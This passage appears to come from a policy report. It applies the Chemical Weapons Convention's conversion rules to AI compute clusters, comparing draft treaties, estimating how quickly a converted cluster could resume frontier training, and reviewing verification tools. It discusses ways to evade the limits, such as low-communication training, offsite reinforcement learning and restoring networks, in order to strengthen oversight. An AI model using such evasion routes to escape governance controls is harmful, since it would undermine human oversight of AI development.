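The draft agreement's definition depends only on a cluster's capacity, whereas the CWC's definition of a production facility depends on a plant's purpose or history. The draft covers a cluster even if its owner has only used it to forecast the weather. It therefore has no separate legal category for clusters that once did frontier training, although Scher and colleagues suggest in their commentary that these might need closer monitoring than others.

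### Moving chips to monitored sites

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country must find its covered clusters, gather them at declared sites and register them. The register lists each cluster's location, its chips and their connections, and the country must update it at least every 90 days. To move chips, a country must give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors may watch the move.

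A cluster's size would mainly determine what happens to it. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, privately owned and monitored from the first day. If a site is too hard to secure, its chips would have to move. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to larger monitored sites, where their owners could still use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

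The timetable for small clusters is inconsistent. The draft article gives countries 120 days to gather every covered cluster, but an appendix allows up to two years to find those with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period seems more realistic, because a cluster that size fits in an ordinary room and uses too little power to stand out.

Under the appendix, large data centres can be "converted into monitored facilities". The owner adds security and monitoring equipment and may keep every chip. This is not conversion in the CWC's sense, because the owner destroys no equipment. The technical staff may also limit the speed of the chips or of the connections between them, which comes closer to the CWC's approach because it removes some of the speed that large-scale training needs.

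### What owners could still do with a cluster

Owners could keep running existing AI models for customers, along with computing unrelated to AI and small training runs. For most companies, this would preserve much of a cluster's commercial value. The draft prohibits certain work and allows the rest, so owners would not have to choose a new purpose in advance. The CWC does require this, including a list of products and yearly quantities. Under the draft, operators may still have to declare what their chips are doing.

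The main weakness of this approach is that running an existing model could become dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to check what a finished model is working on than whether somebody is training a new one. They thought this was acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is already out of date, since AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. If governments adopted the draft today, a cluster limited to inference could still help develop better training methods, which is research the draft is supposed to restrict.

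### Who would inspect the clusters

The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate inspections, under an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China. Each country can veto the technical body's decisions. Both also run their own verification programmes and receive all the information the technical body collects.

Countries would have to accept continuous monitoring at every declared site, at first by inspectors with physical access to the chips. At military and intelligence sites, the technical body could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues concede that this unequal treatment could weaken support for the agreement. The lighter checks would also give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to claim that a data centre was a military or intelligence site.

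Inspectors could visit undeclared sites too. A country would have to admit them within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Council could order one only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The CWC is stricter, at least on paper, because no single state can block a challenge inspection.

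### When chips would have to stop

Under the draft, a country could lose the use of its chips in several situations:

- If the technical body cannot tell whether a cluster is doing banned work, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors or approved devices must continuously confirm that it stays off.
- If the Council finds that a country has broken the agreement, it can require that country to give up AI hardware.
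- If a country withdraws, it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable.
- As a last resort, countries may sabotage, seize or bomb clusters to stop somebody from developing superintelligence.

The first rule could affect far more clusters than the others. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop secure monitoring devices for the chips themselves. Until then, they expect clusters would need constant on-site monitoring or have to shut down. A shortage of inspectors could therefore leave many clusters idle in the first months of an agreement, even though the draft is meant to keep them in use.

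The withdrawal rule is much tougher than anything in the CWC, which a state can leave on 90 days' notice without giving up any factories. It is also hard to enforce, because a government that leaves to build more powerful AI is unlikely to spend its last year in the agreement handing over the chips it needs. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

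### Why the draft does not require destruction

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips. They estimate that if governments also dismantled the industry that makes the chips, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give other governments plenty of time to notice and respond, whereas a country might need very little time if the chips were still in place.

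They decided that this extra safety was not clearly worth losing all the useful work that AI chips do, because they think governments can track the chips and check how owners use them. They also hope that continued access to chips will persuade countries to join, since the draft bars AI chip sales to countries outside the agreement unless the technical body authorises the sale.

Similar reasoning led the CWC's members to allow conversion, but they accepted less risk because a converted plant loses its production line. Under the draft, a large cluster might lose only some network speed, so almost all of the safety would come from monitoring.

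### How the draft uses the chemical weapons precedent

In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues cite the CWC's 97 declared production facilities as evidence that states will declare sensitive sites and accept inspections. They note that states have verifiably destroyed most of these plants, but do not mention that states converted the other 23 or discuss the CWC's conversion rules.

This omission is surprising because the converted plants are closer to their own plan, in which owners would keep using dangerous equipment for peaceful work, under inspection, at publicly known sites. The 74 destroyed plants are a better precedent for scrapping the chips, an option they rejected.

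The draft does contain a very short rule for converting factories that make AI chips. If an owner closes such a factory or switches it to another purpose, the technical body oversees the change, and monitoring ends once the work is satisfactory. A chemical plant faces at least ten years of inspections after its conversion is complete. The draft's own commentary cites the 13 years of inspections at former missile factories under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Ending the checks at once looks like a mistake, since some of the processes for making AI chips also make smartphone chips, and a factory that switched to phone chips could presumably switch back.

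### A similar treaty with OPCW-style institutions

The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a parallel text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same training limits, threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and 120-day period for gathering chips at declared sites. Its rules on switching off clusters that inspectors cannot check, on withdrawal and on repurposed chip factories are also the same.

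The main difference is who makes the decisions. The book's treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference of the Parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, almost the same names as the OPCW's three bodies. The Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority vote is enough to order an inspection of a suspected site. No single country could block an inspection, which makes this version stronger than the one that gives the United States and China a veto.

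This draft is weaker than the other on medium-sized training runs. It lets a developer go ahead if the agency doesn't respond to a proposed run within 30 days, so an overworked agency could allow risky runs by missing the deadline. The other draft requires written approval from two governments.

The book's treaty also has a quick way to make changes. A proposal that the Council recommends takes effect if no member objects within 90 days. This is much like the procedure that Libya and its partners used to reopen the conversion deadline. Governments could use it to add conversion rules later, although a single objection would block them.

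### The "Pause Button"

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls to prevent training above an agreed limit. It emphasizes controls built into the chips more than moving chips to particular sites.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving each chip a licence for a fixed amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows down until an authority issues a new one. They think companies could add this to existing chips through a software update within about a year, though a well-funded owner might bypass it. They also suggest limiting how many chips can work together, for example by requiring slower cables or physically separating groups of chips. An existing cluster would stay where it is and keep working within these limits, and the authority could close it by refusing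 to renew its licences.

The OPCW is one of their models for checking compliance. They list its layers of inspection and suggest an equivalent for each:

| OPCW practice | Proposed equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Inspections of declared sites | Audits of large data centres |
| Sampling and chemical analysis | Records that chips produce of their own calculations |
| Declarations and trade records | Cloud companies' usage logs, linked to verified customers |
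| Challenge inspections | Short-notice inspections of suspected data centres |

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not mention conversion in their account of the CWC. They write that its system makes it difficult for states to run chemical weapons programmes undetected. This is too generous, given how long Syria hid part of its programme. Copying all of the OPCW's layers of verification in an AI agreement would not help much if governments were as reluctant to request challenge inspections as the CWC's members have been.

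### Clusters outside a joint project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would train the most powerful models. If the partnership went well, the remaining private and national projects could join it.

Belfield proposes that chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. The proposal would not ban anyone outside the partnership from frontier training. Companies that stayed out could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. They would keep their existing clusters, which would gradually fall behind.

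This avoids the cost and conflict of taking clusters away from their owners, but it controls only who is in the lead. A company with a large cluster could still train a model as powerful as today's best, or a better one as methods improve. That might be acceptable if the aim is to keep the partnership ahead of its competitors, but not if governments think today's best models are already dangerous. The plan also leaves out China, so it could limit Chinese clusters only by restricting the supply of new chips.

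The partnership's own hardware would go through something closer to conversion. After using a generation of chips to train a frontier model, the partnership could sell or transfer them to licensed companies and public agencies in the participating countries. Licensed organisations might also receive the trained model, and would then need monitoring to prevent them from copying it or giving it dangerous new abilities. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and supplies it to power stations under international inspection. The chips would have new owners and uses but could still train models.

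### How long the limits would last

Any limit on clusters would probably be temporary, which would affect how owners treat their clusters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends leaving a cap on training unchanged for a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start of the agreement would set the conditions for raising it.

Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to expire could spend the time preparing to expand as soon as it does. An owner who expected the cap to expire would want to keep a cluster ready for training, with its fast network intact. The CWC's members had less reason to worry about this because their ban has no end date, so a government could not justify keeping a production line for later.

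Finke also suggests letting countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a third of the notice required in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The period is short because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members would need to be free to respond before that country overtook them. But they could respond in time only if they still had clusters that could quickly return to large training runs, and preventing that kind of standby capability is a central purpose of the CWC's conversion rules. Governments would therefore have to compromise between quick withdrawal and proper conversion of their clusters.

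### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What happens to an existing cluster | When its chips must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A large one usually stays in place under monitoring; the chips of a small one move to a larger site | When inspectors cannot check their use, or as a penalty; a withdrawing country must give up its clusters |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | It stays at a declared site or moves to one | For the same reasons |
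| Al Ramiah and colleagues | It stays in use, with limits on its chips or network | When a licence runs out or the owner breaks the limits |
| Belfield | It stays with its owner, while the newest chips go to the joint project | When a training run breaks national rules |

Under all four proposals, owners would normally keep using their chips, which would be destroyed, if at all, only after a withdrawal or a serious violation. None of these arrangements comes from the CWC's conversion rules. Applying those rules to AI clusters is this report's own comparison, which these researchers have not endorsed.

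### What governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, governments have agreed to much less than any of these proposals would require. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

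The United States and China have mostly agreed to keep talking. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary also said they had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks mentioned this.

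Neither the accord nor the talks have produced rules for converting clusters or reserved frontier training for a joint project. Owners of the largest clusters therefore have no international duty to stop using them for frontier training.

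## Applying the conversion conditions to an AI cluster

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which it built to train frontier models. An international agreement then bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, and lets the company keep the cluster only for running approved models. If the agreement copied the CWC's conversion rules, the company would have to destroy the cluster's specialised equipment, remove the special features of its buildings, give up certain activities and show that the cluster could not quickly return to frontier training.

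### Which equipment is specialised?

Under the CWC's simpler test, equipment is specialised if it belonged to the main production train. Applying this test to the cluster would leave almost nothing to convert. All 100,000 chips took part in frontier training, so they would all count as specialised and the company would have to destroy them. At 2025 prices, the chips would have cost about $3 billion.

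The special-design test is more useful because it identifies what frontier training needs and inference does not. The chips don't qualify, since the same ones are used for both.

The network is a much better candidate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how much data passes between groups of chips, or pods, during training and inference, using Meta's 405-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 405B as an example. For most of its training, each copy of the model ran on a pod of 128 H100s. After each batch of text, about every 6.2 seconds, a pod had to send out its corrections for all the parameters and receive the average of every pod's corrections. This takes about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When a pod answers requests, only text goes in and out, and 85 kilobytes a second is enough. Training across pods therefore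 needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference.

Training software is also distinctive, but destroying it would achieve little. Inspectors who watch workers cut up a reactor know that it is gone. If they watch an engineer delete a program, a copy may still exist on a drive in another country, and anyone can download much of the software for training models.

Model weights, the stored values of a model's parameters, resemble a plant's product more than its equipment. The company needs the weights of approved models for its permitted work, and the same files are the starting point for further training. It could delete the weights of unapproved models, but inspectors again could not rule out copies.

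The CWC counts dedicated spare parts as specialised. An AI agreement would need the same rule for the switches and cables that connect the pods, since a warehouse full of spare switches could undo the conversion.

The buildings at a frontier training site have few special features. The site has an enormous power supply and heavy cooling equipment, but the same chips need both for inference. It differs mainly in the switch rooms and cable routes that join its halls into one machine, and in any dedicated fibre to other data centres. The company could remove these in front of inspectors, but installing new cable is far easier than replacing the ventilation system of a nerve agent plant.

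### How soon could the cluster train again?

The CWC compares a converted plant with an ordinary peaceful plant. This standard works because ordinary chemical plants lack filling machines and nerve agent reactors. It does not work for AI, because a company could meet it without changing anything about its cluster. An ordinary inference cluster with the same chips and network could start a frontier training run just as quickly.

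The CWC's rule for temporary conversion, which compares the time needed to restart production, is a better model. A cluster's reactivation time has two parts, the time to prepare and the time to compute:

reactivation time = preparation + FLOP limit ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Strictly speaking, the banned activity resumes as soon as the run starts. But the run becomes a serious violation only when it passes the limit, so the time to reach the limit is the more useful measure. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, the computing time for the whole cluster is:

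10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

With 5 per cent of its chips, the cluster would need 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. The company could keep using the other 95,000 chips to answer customers' requests.

A newer chip shortens these times. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at 162 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per chip. At the same utilisation, the times are:

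| Size of the run | 100,000 H100s | 5,000 H100s | 100,000 GB200s | 5,000 GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, the draft's limit on further training of existing models | 42 minutes | 14 hours | 19 minutes | 6 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's main limit | 7 hours | 5.8 days | 3 hours | 2.6 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | 19 months | 13 days | 8 months |

The times would be shorter in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on an H100. Better training methods also shorten them without changing the hardware. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, after three years the same cluster could train a model as capable as one trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 minutes.

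Preparation adds little time if the cluster is intact. The company would have to load its training software and data, but it could get these ready in advance.

The CWC does not specify how long rebuilding a dismantled chemical line should take, so any comparison is rough. A government would have to order corrosion-resistant reactors, install them with new pipework and ventilation, and test everything before handling nerve agent. Libya took more than four years to refit Rabta as a pharmaceutical factory, although politics caused some of the delay and Libya was not in a hurry. A determined government might rebuild a weapons line in about a year, which would still be more than 1,000 times the seven hours the cluster needs.

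### Cutting the network

The obvious reply is to restrict the cluster's network. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping fast connections inside each pod of 128 chips but limiting the links between pods to 1 megabit a second. This would divide the hypothetical cluster into about 780 pods, each large enough to run a big model efficiently.

To set this limit, they first assumed that better methods could let pods exchange 100 times less data, 100 times less often. This would cut the traffic needed for training from 131 gigabytes a second to about 13 megabytes a second. They then set the limit about 100 times lower, so that a training run across pods would take roughly 100 times as long.

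For a cluster this large, however, a slowdown of 100 times only turns seven hours into 29 days. To stretch the time to a year, the links would have to be about 12 times slower still, at roughly 10 kilobytes a second. That is less than the 85 kilobytes a second that inference needs, although Scher and Thiergart think operators could compress the text enough to fit.

A pod working alone would take about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is long enough for other governments to respond. But it could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training in 23 days.

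Slow links also make it impractical to load large models. At 1 megabit a second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange training results during these periods, so inspectors would have to control what passes through.

The biggest weakness is that the company could put the fast network back. Scher and Thiergart say that a country could break such an arrangement very easily, and that a limit meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent. Destroying the switches and cables would help, because the company would have to buy and install new ones. But other data centres use the same equipment, so suppliers would have it in stock. One company built a whole frontier data centre in about four months, and replacing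 only the network should take less time. With the new network installed, the cluster could again reach the limit in seven hours.

### Training over slow links

Recent research has also made slow networks less of an obstacle. In low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. The groups can compress these changes before sending them.

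In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens this way. Up to 20 groups, most with eight chips, worked together over ordinary internet connections limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Each group trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so its chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. The model did about as well on several tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost half the draft agreement's main limit.

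A limit of 1 megabit a second would still have seriously delayed this run. If the time for exchanging results had risen in proportion, the groups would have waited between two and ten hours after every 20 minutes of training. The run would have taken 7 to 30 times as long, well short of the 100 times that Scher and Thiergart wanted. A pod of 128 chips would finish its share of the computing sooner than eight chips and spend more of its time waiting, so the limit might slow training more in the hypothetical cluster.

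Google researchers tested another version in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Eight groups of chips trained without waiting for one another and sent their model updates to a central program. The models, with up to 9 billion parameters, matched conventionally trained ones, and the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The groups could use different generations of chips, and extra groups could join for part of the run. A converted cluster could therefore contribute to a banned run for a few hours at a time and return to its permitted work in between.

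Slow links still make training less efficient. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a trade-off at 100 to 200 megabits a second between keeping the chips busy and getting a good model. When eight groups combined their changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 100, the share of time their chips were busy rose from 36 to 85 per cent, but the model became much worse at predicting text. Rahman estimates that training over a 100-megabit connection costs about three times as much as training in one place.

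All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says it is unclear whether low-communication methods can keep up with the largest data centres. But an agreement that limited training to 10²⁴ FLOP would have to stop runs much smaller than those at the frontier, and Lidin and colleagues have already come within a factor of about two of that limit. A bandwidth limit of hundreds of megabits a second would therefore be nearly useless. A limit of 1 megabit a second would still help, but governments would have to review it as the methods improved.

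### Changing the software or the chips

Governments could also try to make the chips unable to train AI models, for example by letting each chip run only software that an authority has approved and digitally signed. The chips already in the cluster may not be secure enough for this, because a government that wanted to cheat could spend heavily on bypassing the restriction.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, and its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. This would greatly change the reactivation calculation, since a company that broke the seals would have to replace the destroyed chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari,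 2026) cites a slower timetable for controls built into new chips, with 18 months to four years of development and then another four years before enough chips have them.

Replacing every H100 with an older chip would add little to the reactivation time. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, performs about 0.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A cluster of 100,000 A100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 22 hours, 15 hours longer than with H100s.

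*Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests controls on memory speed and on the connections inside servers. Memory speed would be a poor target in a converted cluster. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that it is the main constraint on how fast chips generate text, so slowing it would do a lot of damage to the permitted work. Slowing arithmetic would do less damage, since chips that are generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. But chips with a tenth of the H100's arithmetic speed would still reach the limit in about three days.

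Using chips that could only do inference would be a real equivalent of removing the production train. Scher and Thiergart say such chips still need research. The most extreme design would build an approved model's weights permanently into the circuits, so that nobody could train the model further. The owner would then need new chips to correct or replace the model. The 100,000 H100s would also have to go to a joint project or a scrapyard, which comes close to the destruction that conversion is supposed to avoid.

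### Which activities would be banned?

The CWC's limits on what a converted plant may do translate fairly well:

| CWC rule for a converted plant | Equivalent for a converted cluster |
|---|---|
| No Schedule 1 chemicals | No training above the general limit |
| No Schedule 2 chemicals, even though ordinary factories may use them | No training of any size, even though other clusters may do small runs |
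| No highly toxic chemicals without the Council's permission | No unapproved models, and no very large amounts of inference on a single task, without permission |

A complete ban on training is easier to apply than a FLOP limit because inspectors would not have to add up many small runs or judge whether a run had a harmless purpose. Any change to a model's weights inside the cluster would be a breach, much as the presence of a Schedule 2 chemical is a breach at a converted plant.

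The rule on large amounts of inference is needed because a model can often do better if it makes many attempts at a problem or reasons for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes as much computation as a small training run, and argues that governments need rules for inference too. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats small clusters as less of a concern, since dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large ones that governments already monitor. A converted cluster of 100,000 chips is one of those large clusters. The equivalent of a chemical plant's list of products and quantities would be a list of approved models with a limit on the computation for any one task.

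### When inference is part of training

A company that obeyed these rules inside its cluster could still contribute to a banned training run elsewhere. Its chips could run the inference that generates attempts for reinforcement learning, which is often most of the computation, while another site updated the model's weights.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that generating attempts took 49 per cent of each training step's time for ordinary answers and 58 per cent for answers with long reasoning. It also cites earlier measurements of 70 per cent, 85 per cent and, for very long answers, more than 90 per cent. The attempts come from the same software that companies use to serve customers.

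If generating attempts took 90 per cent of the work, a separate site with about 11,000 similar chips could do all the weight adjustments for a run that used the whole converted cluster. That site could be on another continent. A conversion plan under the CWC covers only the plant's immediate neighbours, but a cluster's plan would also have to list every outside system that regularly exchanges models or large amounts of output with it.

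The traffic between the two sites can be small. Miahi and Belilovsky's *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that about 99 per cent of a model's weights, in the 16-bit form used for inference, stay the same after each adjustment, so the training site can send only those that have changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cuts each update from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and a connection of about 0.2 gigabits a second is enough to keep the chips busy 90 per cent of the time. *AuroraRL* (2026) relies on the same property to spread reinforcement learning across regions with links of 1 to 10 gigabits a second.

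A limit of 1 megabit a second would slow this but not stop it. A pod could receive a 140-megabyte update in about 19 minutes. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, an update would take about 18 hours if the same share of the weights changed. That delay would severely hamper reinforcement learning, which works best when the attempts come from a recent version of the model.

A better rule would freeze the weights. The cluster could load an approved model, but not a new version until the inspecting body had approved that too. Each round of reinforcement learning needs a slightly different model, so this rule would break the training loop between the two sites. It would also slow updates for honest companies, including corrections to models that behave badly.

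Freezing the weights would not stop people from using the cluster's answers as training data. A developer could ask an approved model for millions of worked solutions and train another model on them elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the text that a model generates during reinforcement learning as another record of what it has learned, separate from its weights. If text can carry that much of a model's ability, inspectors would have to consider the cluster's ordinary output too, which looks the same whether a customer reads it or trains on it. Converted chemical plants don't really have this problem, because a product such as paint doesn't help anyone build a nerve agent factory.

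### Which conditions carry over?

| CWC condition | What it would mean for the cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion only for a compelling need | Nearly every owner could point to the same lost income and useful services | Fails as a way to choose between clusters |
| Closure until approval | Switch the cluster off, or let isolated pods do inference | Carries over |
| Destruction of specialised equipment | Destroy the fast network between pods and its spares | Carries over, but the chips remain |
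| Removal of special building features | Remove switch rooms, cable routes and dedicated fibre | Carries over, with little effect |
| A list of products and quantities | List approved models and limit the computation for each task | Carries over |
| A description of other facilities on the site | List outside systems that exchange models or large amounts of output | Needs a substitute |
| No Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals | Ban all training and freeze the weights | Needs a substitute |
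| Permission for highly toxic chemicals | Permission for each new model and for very large tasks | Carries over |
| No easier to reconvert than an ordinary plant | Ordinary clusters can start training just as quickly | Fails |
| Measures to prevent a standby capability | The chips could train again within hours of getting their network back | Fails while the chips remain usable for training |

Closing an AI cluster would need a shorter timetable than the CWC's, because the treaty's steps can take a year or more, and AI chips would lose much of their value in that time. Once inspectors had confirmed that its pods were separated, the cluster could keep running in the meantime, as a chemical plant already in peaceful use can.

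The agreement would also have to cover chip upgrades, either by requiring approval for each replacement or by capping the cluster's total computing capacity. If the owner of a converted cluster replaced its H100s with the same number of GB200s, the reactivation time would fall by more than half, even if the new chips did only permitted work. Replacing an ordinary pump, by contrast, does not bring a chemical plant closer to making weapons.

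A minimum reactivation time could replace the two conditions on reconversion and standby capability. For the hypothetical cluster, separate pods and slow links might delay reactivation by about a month if the company left them in place. If the company replaced them, the delay would be the time it took to install a new network. Sealed devices that destroy the chips could provide a much longer delay, but they are not ready. If governments wanted a full year's delay from limits on computing capacity alone, the company could keep only about 80 of its 100,000 H100s.

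## Checking what a converted cluster is doing

To check that a converted cluster still meets its conditions, inspectors would need to confirm that the company's chips are all in place, that the pods are still separate, and that the chips run only approved models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on data centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that training spread over many small data centres would work almost as well as training in one.

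Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, after reviewing the research and interviewing 18 experts. They could outline a plausible solution to every problem they found, but they expect that a determined government could get around the technical checks until engineers have done much more work on them.

### Why inspectors need records made at the time

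Chemical samples can reveal what a plant used to make, but a computation may leave no lasting trace. When a chip starts a new task, new data overwrite the old data in its memory, and the chip looks the same as before. A training run produces a file of model weights, but the owner can copy the file elsewhere and delete the original.

Inspectors therefore have to collect evidence while the cluster is running, which makes any gap in access more serious than at a chemical plant. When the OPCW could not reach the converted plants in Libya and Iraq in 2023, it could still hope to find chemical traces on a later visit. If the recording equipment at a cluster failed for a month, inspectors might never learn what the chips did in that time. The safest rule would require the chips to shut down whenever recording stops.

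### Counting and watching the chips

The simplest check is an inventory. The company declares every chip, with its identity and its pod, and inspectors compare a random sample of entries with the machines. If a share p of the entries is false and inspectors check k of them, their chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s, checking 300 chips would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1,000 were missing. They would need a reliable way to identify each chip, but an ordinary serial number is weak evidence. H100s contain a secret digital key that could identify them, but Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether it would withstand an attack by a capable government.

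After the count, inspectors could seal the cabinets and the routes where fast cables used to join the pods. A closed chemical plant can stay sealed for months, but a working cluster needs constant repairs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's training records to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, the hypothetical cluster would have about 48 failures a day, and repair staff would have to break seals for many of them.

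Cameras would help inspectors supervise the repairs. Data centres already have security cameras, but inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips and network equipment. Cameras and joint monitoring of the exits can together reveal that someone has removed chips, added new ones or reconnected the pods.

None of this requires the company to show anyone its code or models. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of staff. Its main limit is that inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

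### Power readings

The electric current a chip draws rises and falls with the work it is doing. The repeated steps of training produce a different pattern of current from answering requests. Inspectors can measure this pattern from outside the chip without seeing any data.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. A sensor clamped to the chip's power supply recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip sat idle, answered requests or trained a model. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds,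 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Other detectors learn from examples of AI training as well as permitted work. Kimpson cites two from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, which were right 97 and 98 per cent of the time but did much worse against some disguises that were not among their examples. A detector that learns only the permitted work suits a converted cluster, because the cluster's list of approved models is short. Inspectors would need supervised access to the company's chips to make the first recordings, and to make new ones whenever the company made a major change to its software or models.

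Kimpson's test used a small model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour, so they would have to look for patterns across many chips. The recordings of permitted work must also be complete and not falsified. With faulty recordings, the detector either raised alarms almost constantly or missed training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can catch some of these faults by running a known training job and checking that it sets off the alarm.

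Current readings also can't show whether the cluster's answers go to customers or feed reinforcement learning at another site.

Measuring a whole data centre's power use would take far fewer sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector for this purpose, but its power readings came from a computer model instead of a real site. Ansari considers power monitoring ready only for coarse detection, such as spotting a large cluster.

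In principle, inspectors could also use power readings to estimate how much computation the chips had done, then subtract the work the company had declared. But the hypothetical cluster can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. If inspectors could not account for 1 per cent of that, the missing computation would be enough for about 12 training runs at the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips are imprecise, and say they suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. An agreement with such a low limit could not tolerate much undeclared computing at a cluster this size.

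### Recording network traffic

A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. Their device would turn each batch of data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company would store the data.

Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the company to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. The stored data would work partly like a chemical sample, since the company could not change it without being caught. By the same sampling formula, if 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the cluster had.

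Storing the text looks affordable. If each of the cluster's 780 pods moved 85 kilobytes of text a second, the company would collect about 2 petabytes a year, enough to fill roughly 100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The extra data that services attach to each piece of a streamed answer could make the total dozens of times larger.

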